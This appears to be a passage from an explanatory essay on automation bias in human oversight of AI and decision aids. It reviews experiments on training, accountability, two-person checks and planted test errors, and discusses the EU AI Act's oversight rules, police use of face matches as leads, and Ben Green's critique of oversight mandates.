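Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested three kinds of training on 144 students, who then flew the simulated aircraft from Skitka's other experiment, alone or in pairs. All knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. The first group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and the second learned that they had to. The third group also had to check, and learned about omission and commission errors and people's tendency to over-rely on such aids. During the flights, the aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. The averages come from Skitka's NASA report.

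| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Students had to check the aid | 3.31 |
| Students had to check the aid and learned about automation bias | 2.59 |

Students who learned about the bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than the first group. Simply telling students to check had no clear effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages, which the researchers did for half of the students. Even the best-trained group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

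None of the training reduced omission errors. Unlike a wrong instruction, an unannounced event gives people no occasion to remember their training and look at a gauge. The researchers studied only these two kinds of error, so the results don't show whether training also made students less willing to follow correct instructions.

Another of Skitka's studies suggests that people can judge when another source is better than a machine. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer and gauges disagreed over which engine to shut down. The text gave the reliability of each source, and the students mostly followed the more reliable one, showing no preference for the computer on average. In the simulated flights, students also had to remember to look at the gauges while busy with another task.

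The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but the crew study shows that training can reduce one half of the problem.

### Practice with a machine that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an earlier experiment by a Berlin laboratory in which a diagnostic aid gave some trainees false diagnoses, while others were only warned that it could fail. The trainees who had experienced failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But when the aid reported no fault, they watched the system no more closely than the others.

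Bahner and colleagues then used the simulated spacecraft to test the opposite kind of failure, missed faults, on 24 engineering students. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the rest.

In the test that followed, the aid caught nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed this fault too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid later missed another fault, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the other group missed it. The first miss had apparently taught the warned group what the other group had learned in training. Training that includes failures lets people learn this when a missed fault does no harm.

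When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. So trainees seem to need practice with each kind of failure. If the same is true in radiology, practice with false marks will not make radiologists search harder for cancers that an AI leaves unmarked.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment with 88 students that examined how long the effect lasts and also studied looking without seeing. Half of the students received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. Only two of the 44 students who had received the early false diagnosis followed the later one, compared with nine of the other 44.

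This result is encouraging, but the difference was seven people, and the whole experiment took place in one session. Trust fell sharply after the early failure, then slowly recovered as the aid got things right. An AI in a clinic may be right thousands of times between noticeable failures, so radiologists would probably need to repeat the training.

### Military cadets and general knowledge of AI

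The evidence is weaker for training about AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the AI's advice, people with a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those with more. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. The study provides little evidence about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered its AI knowledge questions correctly.

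Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These rates seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

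The gap is large, but training may explain little of it. The cadets took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022 and came from nine countries. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, and guessing would get 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The model adjusts for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

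Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of rounds. This is hard to believe because the advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject nine out of ten correct suggestions. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The study therefore doesn't show whether the cadets' caution led them to make less use of good advice.

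*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for people who use AI systems. The Berlin experiments suggest that such standards should test whether people catch the failures of the particular system they will use, which a quiz about AI would not measure.

### Accountability for the right outcome

In a separate experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students that they would be accountable for different aspects of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people are accountable for. Border officers who must explain long queues, for instance, have little reason to recheck a face that the software has matched.

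Professional pilots did not respond in the same way when Mosier and colleagues held them accountable, perhaps because they already felt responsible for the safety of a flight. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later test in which 52 students had to tell friends from enemies with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but not if they were held accountable. With about 13 people in each condition, this is only weak evidence that accountability helps.

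Accountability can also worsen automation bias if it covers only one kind of error. A radiologist who might be sued over a missed cancer, but never over a needless recall, has a reason to follow every mark the software makes. A hospital would have to review both kinds of error to encourage careful checking.

### Two people looking at the same output

The crew study also compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs in which both students were responsible for monitoring the gauges and map. Pairs did not make clearly fewer errors of either kind.

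Two independent checkers would have missed far fewer events. On average, crews of either size missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each miss 31% independently, both miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 of the six events. With this many crews, a difference that large would have been hard to overlook, but a small benefit could have gone undetected.

The pairs were handicapped because only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through. Real crews have other duties too, though. Skitka suggests another cause, social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. A parallel NASA study found that automation bias persisted among professional pilots in two-person crews, but the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

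Even two diligent people may make the same mistake, because both see the same misleading evidence. In the earlier example, two reviewers each accept 40% of false face matches. Suppose half of these matches are easy to reject and the other half are close look-alikes, and each reviewer accepts 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the look-alikes.

| Second reviewer's situation | False matches that both accept |
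|---|---|
| Every false match is equally hard, and the reviewers judge independently | 16% |
| Half are easy and half are hard, and the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's answer | 25% |
| As above, but the second reviewer knows that the first accepted, and gives way in half of the cases they would have rejected | 32.5% |

In a blind check, a second reviewer judges the match without knowing the first one's answer. In this example, the blind check reduces accepted false matches from 40% to 25%, while an informed check, where the second reviewer knows the first answer, achieves only half of that reduction. Both checks can also lose true matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of true matches and both must accept a match before anyone acts, a blind check could lose up to 19% of true matches.

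If both reviewers see the machine's verdict, it can lead them to the same mistake even when the second does not know the first's answer. In breast screening, one of the two radiologists can read the mammogram without the AI. Hiding the verdict is harder in face matching, because a reviewer who receives a pair of photos can guess that the software matched them. A police force could mix in pairs that the software had rejected, so that receiving a pair would reveal less, but reviewers would have more faces to compare.

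Informed checks are still useful. An earlier experiment showed that second readers in breast screening can correct an AI's mistakes. Two people who disagree may also find the reason by discussing it, though they should record their own answers first.

### Planted errors

An organisation can't rely on real errors to measure how good its checkers are, because such errors are rare and many are never discovered. Airports instead use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns afterwards that it was a test. The share of these artificial threats that screeners report is their catch rate.

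A police force could likewise add test alerts that pair a passer-by with a similar-looking stranger, and a hospital could add old mammograms with cancers that its AI had failed to mark. Radiologists may well not notice the added cases, since none in Evans's hospital study reported noticing the 100 that researchers had slipped into their work.

The number of planted errors determines how precise the estimate is. If checkers catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the 95% margin is approximately

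1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a checker catches 50 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The table shows how long one checker would take to see enough planted errors when handling 60 cases a day, if one case in 50 is a test.

| Planted errors | Margin around a catch rate of 50% | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points | 21 |
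| 100 | ±10 points | 83 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 333 |

A team of 20 could get through 100 planted errors in about four days. That is enough for a rough team average but not for ranking the members. Even if two people had each checked 100 planted errors, and one had caught 60 and the other 50, the margin of error on that 10-point difference would be about 14 points. To have a good chance of showing that a new training course had raised the catch rate from 50% to 60%, the organisation would need to plant almost 400 errors before the course and as many after it.

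The measured catch rate also depends on which errors the organisation plants. Obvious mismatches would inflate it, so the best test material is errors the system has really made. The organisation must also count how often checkers reject correct output. Frequent tests may make checkers more alert, in which case the catch rate would be lower in a workplace without tests. The organisation should reveal a planted alert before anyone, especially armed police, can act on it. If checkers learn the answer straight after each test, the tests also serve as the failure training that worked in Berlin.

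### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on liability for failed oversight, summarises this as requiring that overseers know what the system can and can't do, watch for automation bias in themselves, read the results correctly, and can reject a result or shut the system down. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

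Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport e-gates. EU or national lawmakers can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Mistakes by these authorities can lead to someone being detained, so broad use of the exemption would remove much of the protection.

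The Act doesn't say that the second person must judge without seeing the first one's answer, although the word "separately" suggests two independent judgments. Its preamble allows one of the two to be the system's operator, and says that automatically logging both verifications could be enough. An organisation could arguably comply by using two people who see the same score and each other's answers, but a second checker adds least under that arrangement.

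None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments were in force by 29 July 2026. They move the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, specifies that the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 26. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

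It will also be hard to say when oversight is good enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with an older EU data protection rule that restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Rubber-stamping the output might seem to satisfy the older rule, but Article 14 requires effective oversight. The paper points out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough" from which to derive a threshold.

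*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Article's duties into questions for employers, such as whether the interface is designed to reduce automation bias and whether more than one person oversees each case. An employer could truthfully answer yes to both without knowing how many errors its staff catch. It could measure this by planting errors, though a regulator would still have to decide what result is acceptable.

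### A face match as a lead

Many American police departments treat a face match only as a lead, which can direct an investigation but can't justify an arrest. Detroit accepted a stricter rule in 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest. Its officers may not arrest someone because of a face match alone, or because a witness picked the person from a line-up that directly followed the match. The line-up restriction is needed because a witness may choose the same look-alike as the software.

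A lead-only rule has an advantage over a second reviewer because it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at comparing faces. It requires officers to look for evidence that the software could not have influenced, such as where the suspect was at the time. Its weakness is enforcement, since police have made arrests that broke such rules. A judge who asked to see the independent evidence before signing a warrant would be a better safeguard than a rule that detectives enforce themselves.

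### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring such oversight can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, so the rules create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, defend it by pointing to the human reviewer, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would instead require the agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit this evidence for public review.

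*Humanwashing* (2026) cites Green's paper together with Madeleine Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", Elish's term for people who take the blame when a system they barely control fails.

Many experiments support the first part of Green's argument, but it is too sweeping if it means that checkers achieve nothing, since reviewers in the London trials rejected up to half of the false alerts. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to test, because testing it would require knowing what agencies would have adopted without those rules. The Metropolitan Police's defence of live facial recognition fits this claim, since it relies on human review, and the force's public log omits the results of that review.

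Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. But they treat this as a design problem that an organisation can work on. In their framework, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, which must be evaluated rather than assumed. The framework also shares oversight between the person at the screen, others who monitor the system's results over days or weeks and can have it retrained, and compliance staff who enforce legal requirements. For example, a radiologist may never notice that an AI tends to miss one kind of tumour, but a colleague who reviews a year of missed cancers might.

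Both sides want evidence that oversight works, so much of the remaining disagreement is about when an agency must have it. If mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, an agency can reasonably start using a system and improve the checks as it learns. That is much harder to defend when a single mistake can put someone in jail for months, and Green's demand for proof beforehand seems right in such cases. In either case, failing a test of oversight should have consequences. A police force whose reviewers catch only 30% of planted false matches should have to raise the threshold, restrict what officers may do after an alert, or switch the system off.
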